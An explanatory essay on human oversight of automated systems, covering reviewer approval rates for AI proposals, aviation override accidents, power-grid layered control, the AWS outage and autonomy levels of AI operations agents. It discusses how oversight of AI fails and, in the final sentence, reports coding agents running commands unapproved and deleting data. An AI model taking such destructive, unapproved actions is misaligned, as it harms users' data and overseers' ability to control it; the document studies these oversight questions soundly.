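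In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists looked for a severely narrowed heart valve with and without an AI's advice. With the advice, their accuracy, measured as the probability of ranking a patient with the condition above one without it, rose from 86.5% to 88.3%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.064). The cardiologists who accepted more of the advice generally improved more. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* reports a much larger gain, 42.6 points on subtle cases, for emergency specialists looking for collapsed lungs.

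In both of these studies, the AI corrected people's mistakes. Evidence of people correcting an AI's mistakes is scarcer, but the heart-sound trial provides some. Participants were more accurate than the AI in each of the last three blocks, though they would have done even better without its help. In the first block, when the AI was 90% accurate, their changes to its answers made the results worse.

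### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

A participant who approved every answer would have scored 90% in that first block, nine points more than the average participant, and zero in the last block, with the same 100% approval rate in both.

More generally, an approval rate depends on the proposals as well as on the reviewer. Let q be the share of proposals that are bad, h the share of bad ones that the reviewer refuses, and f the share of good ones that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

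approval rate = 1 − qh − (1 − q)f

Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 proposals, of which 30 are bad. The first studies them all and rejects exactly the 30 bad ones. The second rejects 30 at random, which on average stops about one bad proposal. Both approve 97% of the proposals.

When bad proposals are rare, the approval rate barely changes with how carefully people review them. If one in 1,000 permission requests were dangerous and Claude Code's users caught 13.6% of those, as the testers did, catching all of them would lower the users' approval rate only from 97% to about 96.9%.

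A high approval rate can even result from a reviewer's control. If an operator always refuses plans that let the warehouse get too warm, and the developers adjust the planning program to stop proposing them, the operator will end up approving nearly everything. Under the working test, the operator still has functional control over how warm the warehouse gets, because they would have refused a plan that let it get too warm.

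This operator's approval record looks the same as that of an operator who has stopped reading. To tell them apart, someone has to insert a bad proposal and see whether the operator approves it, as in the Anthropic experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing this routinely and giving reviewers who miss the planted errors a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such testing is also a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff instead of the system.

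## When people can override: evidence from aviation

Overriding a machine is harder than approving its proposals, because the machine is already acting while the person works out what to do. Aviation provides unusually good evidence on overrides. Airline pilots train for emergencies and can switch off most of their automation, and flight recorders log what both pilots and computers did, often to the second.

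Lundberg and Johansson (2020), in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators*, break control into three points, where a person can receive information, decide, and affect the process. To override a machine, then, a person must know that it is acting, understand what it is doing, and have a control that works. The accidents below show that the machine must also not repeat the action after the person has corrected it.

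Pilots can fail to notice a problem even when they have plenty of time. *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) gives the example of Korean Air Lines flight 007, which strayed into Soviet airspace in 1983, probably in part because the pilots did not notice that the autopilot was still holding a compass heading instead of following the planned route. They had more than five hours to notice before a Soviet fighter shot the aircraft down. Barshi, a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, borrows a description of such automation as "strong, silent, and wrong". He argues that designers cannot prevent every error but can at least make powerful automation show what it is doing.

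### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Mitchell and colleagues fear that people overseeing AI agents will lose practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar loss among operators of automated systems, along with other problems, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator gets the rare and difficult cases, which need more skill than routine work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

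She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. This happened on China Airlines flight 006 in 1985, when one of a Boeing 747's four engines lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot held the wings nearly level against the uneven thrust until it no longer could. The aircraft then rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew recovered it. US investigators concluded that the captain had relied too much on the autopilot, which had masked the approaching loss of control.

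Later experiments suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they could still scan their instruments and steer by hand fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that are usually automated, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map or recognising a failed instrument. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016), however, found a loss of manual skill when they asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Pilots with less recent practice, such as long-haul captains, flew it less accurately.

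Surprise makes a takeover harder still. In an earlier study, Casner and colleagues (2013) gave pilots well-practised emergencies at unexpected moments. The pilots responded more slowly and less consistently than in the familiar training versions. Results from a scheduled test may therefore overstate how well a pilot would take over on an ordinary flight.

### Überlingen, 2002: two opposite instructions

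Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The units on two converging aircraft exchange data and coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends. Each unit first warns its crew of nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a "resolution advisory", a spoken command to climb or descend that the pilots normally carry out by hand.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

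| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller in Zurich begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew is already starting down |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS commands the Boeing to descend faster |
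| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not notice the message |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, killing all 71 people |

The controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert, and nobody had told him. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich by phone.

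In the Tupolev, a pilot with no duties on that flight pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call ended the discussion and seemed to confirm the decision to descend. The crew had also seen the Boeing's lights, but could not judge its height by eye in the dark.

The BFU concluded that the controller's order for the Tupolev to descend, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also told the Boeing to descend. TCAS would have prevented it if the Tupolev had climbed. The controller did not know about the TCAS commands because the system did not send them to the ground. His radar picture also took 12 seconds to refresh.

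The rules did not settle which instruction the pilots should obey. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions and described a TCAS command as a recommendation, yet prohibited manoeuvring against one. Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* notes that US rules already gave TCAS priority. It also describes a near miss in Japan in January 2001, when a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS. The two airliners were carrying 677 people, and their pilots avoided a collision only after they saw each other.

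Three months after the Überlingen collision, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even against a controller's instruction. ICAO changed its procedures accordingly in November 2003. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft conflicting instructions.

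The new rule gave pilots less discretion but made it easier for them to avoid a collision, because each crew can now rely on the other to follow its half of the plan. It also gives priority to the system that has the most recent data on both aircraft and can coordinate them. Engineers later changed the software as well. TCAS could already reverse its commands if one crew flew the wrong way, but only when the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height, and at Überlingen they descended almost together. Version 7.1 can reverse its commands in that situation.

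### The Boeing 737 MAX: a correction that did not last

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this. If the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too large, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down, an adjustment known as trimming. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

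Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a large angle, MCAS would trim the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released the switch, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator. Two other switches cut power to the trim motor, and the pilots then had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that protection for MCAS.

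On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a newly fitted sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from take-off, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and heights. About two minutes into the flight, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots corrected the trim, and MCAS activated again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes.

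The captain countered these activations for over five minutes, usually trimming nose-up for three to nine seconds each time. Meanwhile the first officer was working through a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering a controller, who kept assigning new headings. The captain then handed over control without mentioning how much he had been trimming. During the next 50 seconds, MCAS trimmed down for about 23 seconds in total, and the first officer trimmed up for about ten. He was soon pulling on the column with more than 90 pounds of force, but the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

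The first officer had a working switch and used it five times in those 50 seconds. His corrections were too short to fully reverse MCAS's inputs, so the error accumulated. He had little chance of understanding why, because neither the manuals nor the training covered MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors did not work on aircraft without an optional display.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft to Jakarta the evening before, with the same faulty sensor. After several activations, the captain used the switches that cut power to the trim motor. He turned the power back on, but the problem returned, so he turned the power off again for the rest of the flight. The crew had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before departure and had another pilot in the cockpit to help. After landing, they reported some of the faults but not the stall warning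 or their use of the switches, so the next crew did not learn of the remedy.

Knowing the remedy was not enough to save Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Boeing and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had already told airlines to use the switches that cut power to the trim motor. After a false sensor reading, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after it stopped. Five seconds after he finished, MCAS activated again. He countered that too, and the crew then cut power to the motor, but the tail was still set nose-down. They had to keep pulling on the column, and the first officer reported that the hand wheel was not working. At high speed, air pressure on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn. About half a minute before impact, the crew apparently restored power and briefly trimmed the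 nose up. MCAS activated five seconds later, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a malfunction within three seconds, as the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reported from the Indonesian investigation. The Ethiopian captain made his first correction about 12 seconds after the trim began to move. A slide in the record of a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, based on an internal Boeing document, described a slow response as "10 seconds catastrophic". In that scenario, a pilot who took longer than ten seconds could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed.

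The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of its assumption were weak because they moved the tail as MCAS would but did not reproduce the sensor fault behind the movement. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem, without the shaking column and conflicting instruments that the accident crews faced. The tests also did not include repeated activation. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the Indonesian finding that these assumptions about pilots did not fit the hazard's classification as merely "major".

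MCAS gave the pilots a task that restarted every few seconds and took up attention they needed for diagnosis. A reaction time doesn't capture that demand, because it describes one response to one event, as in the race against a commit point. According to Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, Boeing's redesigned MCAS activates only if both sensors agree, only once in response to a false reading, and never trims so far that a pilot can't counter it with the column.

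### Qantas flight 72: hands on the controls

The pilots of Qantas flight 72 had a similar problem in an Airbus A330, in which computers process the pilot's sidestick inputs before moving the control surfaces. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air-data units began sending brief false values. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew received warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast (Australian Transport Safety Bureau [ATSB], final report, 2011).

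About two minutes later, while the captain was flying by hand, the nose dropped sharply. He pulled back on the sidestick, which at first seemed to have no effect, and the aircraft lost 650 feet before it responded. A smaller drop followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they hit the ceiling. The crew landed safely at Learmonth, on Australia's west coast.

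The computers had a filter for false data. If one angle-of-attack reading differed from the others, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live readings. But they could accept a second false spike if it was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended. They did so, acted on an angle of about 50 degrees when the true angle was about two, and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

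The captain was in control by the usual definition, since he had switched to flying by hand. But a protection that could override his sidestick was still running, and nothing in the cockpit indicated that it was about to act. The aircraft had two good sensors, but its computers did not use their data well. Airbus changed the filter. The ATSB knew of no other case in which this flaw had caused a dive in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

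### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

The protection that misfired on flight 72 is one of a set called flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load. Airbus uses hard limits. In normal operation, a pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side cannot bank beyond 67 degrees, and one who pulls it fully back cannot stall the aircraft or load it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity. The Boeing 777 and 787 use soft limits. The controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pushes or pulls hard enough can exceed it.

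Supporters of soft limits argue that a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to save it. They cite China Airlines flight 006, whose crew pulled about five times the force of gravity while recovering from a dive. The 747 was badly bent, but everyone survived. Hard limits let a pilot command the aircraft's maximum safe performance without having to judge where that maximum is. When US Airways flight 1549 lost both engines in 2009, the captain could hold the stick back just above the Hudson River without stalling. The NTSB counted this as a benefit, but also found that the same software had reduced his final nose-up command, so the aircraft hit the water harder than it might have.

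The computers also drop some of the hard limits when their data are unreliable. This happened on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, when ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The autopilot disconnected and the stall protection switched off, so the pilots had to take over when the aircraft was hardest to fly, as Bainbridge would have predicted. One of them pulled the nose up into a stall. The crew never recovered from it, and 228 people died.

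Accident statistics do not settle which design is safer. Airbus's yearly figures show a much lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents in airliners with envelope protection than in the generation before them. But Airbus counts the 777 and 787 in the same generation as its own aircraft, so the comparison does not separate hard limits from soft ones. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways, but the figures do suggest that some protection is better than none, even with accidents like the one on flight 72.

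### Taking control from a pilot who does not respond

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to the US Air Force, such crashes caused about three quarters of pilot deaths in the F-16. The aircraft already had ground warnings, but an unconscious pilot cannot respond to them.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which the Air Force began fitting to F-16s in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It waits until only about a second and a half remains to avoid hitting the ground, then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and returns control to the pilot.

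In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. His F-16 dived from about 17,000 feet, faster than sound, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) began to pull up at under 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The manufacturer's count deserves some caution because some pilots might have recovered unaided, though an unconscious pilot is unlikely to have done so.

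Auto GCAS and MCAS both move the controls without the pilot's approval, but Auto GCAS is much easier for pilots to work with. Its designers ranked avoiding harm and not obstructing the pilot above preventing collisions. A pilot can cancel a recovery with a switch on the stick, but normally has no reason to, because the system waits until after an alert pilot would have acted. This wait also leaves the pilot in control of almost the whole flight. However, the system does not detect other aircraft, and an error in its map or position estimate could make it fail.

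### The same authority, with different results

International rules gave the captain of every airliner described here final authority over the aircraft in flight, but that authority did not determine what happened. The Tupolev's crew received two credible instructions and had no clear rule for choosing between them. The Lion Air crew had a switch whose effect lasted five seconds, and the Qantas captain's sidestick briefly had no effect.

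Speed alone explains little of this. It mattered in the first seconds of the Qantas dive and is the reason Auto GCAS exists, but Lion Air flight 610 lasted about 11 minutes. The crews in the accidents needed better data, a clearer picture of what the automation was doing, or a way to make their corrections last.

Accident reports make overrides seem to fail more often than they do, because nobody investigates the many flights on which a pilot disconnects a malfunctioning autopilot and carries on. The two Lion Air flights make a fairer comparison. The aircraft, the false reading, the software and the captain's authority were the same on both. The first crew found the switches that would keep MCAS off and landed in Jakarta, and the next crew, who had not heard about them, crashed the following morning.

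## Slow settings over fast loops: power grids and cloud services

Most people who run automated systems change the target and leave the machine to reach it, as the warehouse operator does by entering a new temperature. They seldom take over the task themselves, as a pilot usually does when overriding the automation. Engineers call this arrangement, in which a slow outer level sets a target and a fast inner level follows it, layered control. It is a serious problem for the claim that functional control goes to whichever component acts fastest, because the fastest component is following a target that a slower one set.

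### A motor that follows a target

Suppose an electric motor drives a conveyor belt in the warehouse. Every ten seconds, a planning program counts the waiting pallets and sets a target speed. A controller on the motor measures the actual speed and adjusts the voltage a thousand times a second, or 10,000 times between updates from the program.

Call the target x and the actual speed z, and suppose the motor closes the gap between them at a rate proportional to the gap:

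ε dz/dt = x − z

Here ε is the motor's response time, 0.1 seconds. If the program raises the target from 1,000 to 1,200 revolutions per minute, the motor reaches about 1,199 within half a second. The belt then runs at the new speed for the other nine and a half seconds.

Under the working test, the planning program has functional control over the belt's speed. If it had chosen 900, the belt would have run at 900, and nothing would have corrected that before the next update. If the controller had applied too much voltage for a millisecond, it would have compensated after its next reading. A faster controller would strengthen the program's control, not weaken it as the speed claim predicts, because a smaller ε brings the belt to the chosen speed sooner.

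The same reasoning applies to any slow variable x and fast variable z that obey

dx/dt = f(x, z)

ε dz/dt = g(x, z)

If ε is small, z changes quickly whenever g is not zero, so it soon settles at a value where g(x, z) = 0. That value, h(x), depends only on x. From then on, the slow variable follows dx/dt = f(x, h(x)), and the fast variable has no independent influence. Engineers call this time-scale separation. In the early 1950s the mathematician Andrey Tikhonov proved that the approximation becomes exact as ε shrinks to zero, if the fast variable is stable and starts close enough to h(x).

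Whoever builds the fast level still determines the function h. The controller settles when the motor's speed sensor reading matches the target, so if the sensor reads 5% too low, a target of 1,200 produces a true speed of 1,263. The program can still speed the belt up or slow it down, but the belt always runs faster than the program's target.

### When the slow level loses control

An unstable fast level does not settle. Suppose an electrician connects the speed sensor backwards, so that ε dz/dt = z − x. Any gap between z and x then doubles every 0.07 seconds. By the delay limit for errors that grow by themselves, only an overseer with readings less than 0.1 seconds old could stabilise the motor. The planning program acts every ten seconds, which is too slow.

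The fast level may also reach a limit. A motor that cannot exceed 1,500 revolutions per minute will turn at 1,500 whether the program sets a target of 1,600 or 2,000. For any target above 1,500, the program no longer controls the speed, even though nothing has broken.

A third danger is that irreversible damage can happen between updates. If a pallet jams and the belt tears two seconds later, the program's next update has only a one-in-five chance of coming before the tear.

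The slow level also has to change its settings slowly enough for the fast loop to keep up. If the program changed the motor's target speed 20 times a second, the motor would never reach one target before the next arrived, and h(x) would no longer describe its speed.

### Keeping a power grid at 50 hertz

Electricity grids use layered control on a very large scale. Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and the big generators across most of the continent turn in step with it. When customers draw more power than the generators receive from their turbines, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Several levels respond, each slower than the one before:

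| Level | What responds | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | The heavy rotors of the generators slow down and release stored energy | At once |
| Primary reserve | A governor at each power station raises output in proportion to the fall in frequency | Within 30 seconds |
| Secondary reserve | The grid operator's central computer sends new set-points to power stations | Within about 5 minutes |
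| Tertiary reserve | Human dispatchers, or programs they supervise, call on further plants | About 15 minutes or more |
| Scheduling | Markets and grid operators decide which plants will run | Hours to a day ahead |

Suppose a grid's rotors store energy E equal to four seconds of its full output of 30,000 megawatts (MW), and a 1,000 MW power station fails. At first, the frequency falls at a rate of

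50 × 1,000 / (2E) = 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 120,000) ≈ 0.2 Hz per second

If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall to 49 Hz in about five seconds. European grids start to disconnect customers automatically at around that level. Inertia involves no decision by anyone and only gives the governors time to act.

Together, the governors follow a rule of the form

P = P₀ + K(50 − f)

where P is their output, P₀ is their set-point and f is the frequency. If K is 10,000 MW per hertz, the governors replace the missing 1,000 MW once the frequency has settled at 49.9 Hz. They cannot return it to 50, because at 50 the rule gives no extra power. The central computer does that by raising P₀ by 1,000 MW over the next few minutes. The dispatchers then bring in other plants, so that the reserves are free for the next failure.

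The governors have functional control over whether the grid survives the first half minute, because nothing else could make up for their mistakes in time. Five minutes later the central computer controls the frequency, and an hour later dispatchers control which plants supply the power. All of them work towards 50 Hz, a target engineers set generations ago. Each fast level holds the system steady until the next one can act. Spain's voltage control in 2025 had much weaker fast levels.

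### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal, with nearly 60 million people, lost power at 12:33 p.m. The last supplies returned after about 17 hours, according to the UK Energy Research Centre's commentary *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026). ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage.

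Voltage, unlike frequency, varies from place to place. Grid operators control it mainly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current circuit without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A lightly loaded transmission line supplies reactive power, so voltage tends to rise when less power is flowing.

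ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual findings, distinguishes automatic from manual voltage control. Generators and some electronic devices can absorb or supply reactive power automatically. Operators have to manually connect or disconnect lines and shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) and change the ratio between a transformer's two voltages.

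Much of the automatic level in Spain's grid was not controlling voltage. Under Spanish rules, wind and solar plants kept reactive power in a fixed ratio to the useful power they produced, so they did not respond to changes in voltage. Large conventional plants had to respond, but some absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

At 12:03, power and voltage began to swing across the grid, and the oscillation lasted almost five minutes. Others followed at 12:16 and 12:19. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own report, identifies a control fault in one solar plant in the province of Badajoz as the suspected cause. Operators followed a procedure they had agreed with their French counterparts. They connected more lines, cut exports and set a direct-current link to send a constant 1,000 MW to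 France. Because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations, they also disconnected some shunt reactors. The oscillations died down, but all these measures tended to raise the voltage.

By 12:22 the voltage was climbing, though still within its limits, and operators began to reconnect reactors. They also asked for a gas-fired plant in Andalusia to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start. At 12:32 about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. According to ENTSO-E, operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching took too long to process.

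The collapse took 27 seconds:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects a transformer in Granada, with 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
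| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage on the nearby transmission network rose from just under 418 kilovolts to 424. It rose again as each later group disconnected, so every disconnection made the next more likely. As in the motor example, the fast level was unstable, and the voltage rose far too quickly for anyone to control it by switching reactors by hand.

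The protections acted within fractions of a second, but people had chosen their thresholds beforehand. ENTSO-E found that many of these settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. When the transformer disconnected, the voltage in Granada was within Spain's 435-kilovolt limit for its 400-kilovolt network. Red Eléctrica infers that the transformer's ratio was still set for the low voltages of a few minutes earlier, which made the voltage on its other side too high.

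Another fast defence made the problem worse. As the frequency fell, relays disconnected pumping stations at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz and then other customers at 49 Hz. The relays worked as designed, but their designers had a different kind of failure in mind. Disconnecting customers helps when the grid is short of generation, but it also raises the voltage, and high voltage was causing the generators to disconnect.

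The direct-current link to France kept sending out 1,000 MW almost to the end of the collapse, while Spain was desperately short of power. Its electronics could have changed the flow very quickly, but operators had earlier set a constant flow to calm the oscillations, and the link had no function for responding to frequency. Red Eléctrica says that the French grid operator declined to activate one when the two companies designed the link years before. That setting and that design decision determined what the link did during the collapse.

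Other automatic actions limited the damage. Cutting the lines to France kept the rest of Europe supplied. CSN (2026), Spain's nuclear regulator, reported that the Spanish reactors running at full power shut down automatically. Spanish nuclear plants also have diesel generators that start automatically when the voltage or frequency of their emergency supply drops. These actions left people with no urgent decision to make, which is what reactor safety systems are designed to do.

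### The dispute over Spain's voltage control

Red Eléctrica puts much of the blame on power plants that failed to absorb enough reactive power or disconnected when they should have stayed on. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, focuses more on how Red Eléctrica ran the grid. Both accounts come from interested parties, because Red Eléctrica ran the grid and two large Spanish electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's work. ENTSO-E's panel did not assign liability, but it listed problems on both sides among the causes.

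EPRI reports that operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 reactors, connected five lines and twice changed the voltage setting of the link to France. They switched one reactor six times in three hours. Software that warns operators about voltage risks typically runs every five, ten or fifteen minutes, so a burst of switching can leave the grid in a state the software has not yet analysed. EPRI did not know which tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or what they displayed that morning.

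The control room operators were in effect doing the work of a fast control loop by hand, and could not do it well because the voltage was changing faster than they could safely act and check the results. EPRI notes that automatic reactor switching works but that Spain had not widely installed it. ENTSO-E's panel recommended detailed study of how to use such reserves, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026).

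Schedules that should have changed slowly were also changing fast. Solar plants can alter their output within seconds when the market price changes, and if they keep reactive power at a fixed ratio to active power, their reactive power changes too. ENTSO-E found that some of these changes affected the grid about as quickly as switching equipment on or off. Red Eléctrica wants every scheduled change spread over ten minutes, because the current changes over 100 to 120 seconds stress the grid. That would restore some of the difference in speed between slow settings and fast loops that layered control depends on.

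UKERC quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of Europe even with significantly higher inertia. UKERC puts more weight on the rules. Wind and solar plants were technically able to control voltage, and Red Eléctrica had asked for a rule requiring them to do so, but the regulator had not yet approved it. The regulator works over months and years, yet its rules determined that equipment able to react in seconds did nothing about the voltage.

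### The AWS outage of October 2025

Six months later, two copies of the same program at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other firms, interfered with each other and caused a fault that neither could repair. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how it happened. All times are US Pacific.

DynamoDB is a database service that many of AWS's other services depend on. To reach it, a computer looks up the service's name in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which returns the address of a machine that can take the request. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically, because machines fail and new ones come into service all the time.

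The updating system had two levels. A program called the DNS Planner monitored the machines and periodically drew up a plan of which ones should receive requests and in what shares. This plan was the set-point for the faster level, where a program called the DNS Enactor put the latest plan into effect. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor in different locations, so that the others could carry on if one failed.

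Shortly before midnight on 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. Unusual delays then slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor started to delete plans that were much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
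5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the active one. Every address in the record disappeared.

No Enactor could repair the record, because losing the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that blocked all further updates. The Planner could still make correct plans, but they had no effect.

A second check of the plan's age just before the overwrite might have caught the mistake. The deletion was a commit point for the automation, which could not undo it. People could undo it, but only after working out what was wrong.

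The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers started investigating immediately and identified the DNS records as the source at 12:38 a.m. By 1:15, temporary measures had reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools the engineers needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored all the records at 2:25, two hours and 37 minutes after the outage began, and customers regained their connections over the next 15 minutes.

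The outage continued after the records were restored. AWS also rents out virtual servers, which run on physical machines. A management program has to keep a "lease" on each physical machine by checking it every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, the leases gradually expired. When it returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before it could finish them. It put the failed attempts back in the queue, which made the queue longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. After several attempts, engineers began at 4:14 to limit incoming work and restart some of the program's machines, and they had all the leases back by 5:28.

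A backlog in setting up network connections then disrupted a third automatic system, which tested whether machines were healthy. It removed some healthy machines from service because their connections were not ready yet, then put them back when they passed the next test. The constant changes overloaded the testing system, causing it to remove even more capacity. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m., and all the healthy machines returned to service. According to AWS, the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 and a half hours after it began.

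The automation was far faster than the engineers throughout, but from 11:48 p.m. only the engineers could make DynamoDB reachable again, and their work determined how long the outage lasted. They twice regained control by slowing automation down or switching it off, and afterwards AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. The speed claim fits the moment of the deletion but not the hours that followed.

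### What AI systems may change in a cloud service

Software companies increasingly use AI to investigate failures like this one. Whether such a system gains functional control depends partly on which level it is allowed to change. In Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on many machines, an engineer declares a desired state, such as ten running copies of a payment service, and controllers continually compare the actual state with it. If an AI agent stops one copy, a controller starts another. But if the agent changes the set-point from ten copies to zero, the controllers remove all ten, even though the agent acts no faster than in the first case.

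Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, reviewed 22 systems based on language models and recorded the most that each did without a new human decision when its developers evaluated it:

| Level | What the system may do | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Score or rank data that someone supplies | 0 |
| L1 | Advise a person, who chooses and carries out every action | 14 |
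| L2 | Choose its own queries, but only read | 6 |
| L3 | Carry out an action after a person approves it | 0 |
| L4 | Carry out actions that people have approved in advance, within limits | 2 |

Twenty of the 22 systems therefore could not change the service. The other two worked within narrow limits. Nissist carries out the troubleshooting-guide steps that its software supports and passes the rest to an engineer. Its developers tested it with 20 engineers and five incidents. STRATUS repairs faults by itself and can undo its changes. Its developers tested it on simulated services. Its safety guarantee assumes that undoing a change restores the earlier state and that only one agent makes changes at a time. AWS's three Enactors would not have met the second assumption.

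Neither test measured whether the system improved recovery in a live service. Zhao and colleagues found such evidence for only one system elsewhere in the literature, an older program called Narya. Over fifteen months, Narya predicted failures of cloud machines and chose preventive actions from a small set. They argue that the evidence was strong because Narya had few options and the conditions for safety were narrow.

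The published tests in the survey offer little support for giving an AI system broad write access to a live service. The survey does not measure how much access companies give AI in practice, because it covers only published evaluations. Many users of coding agents, for instance, let the agents run commands without approving each one, and some agents have deleted data.

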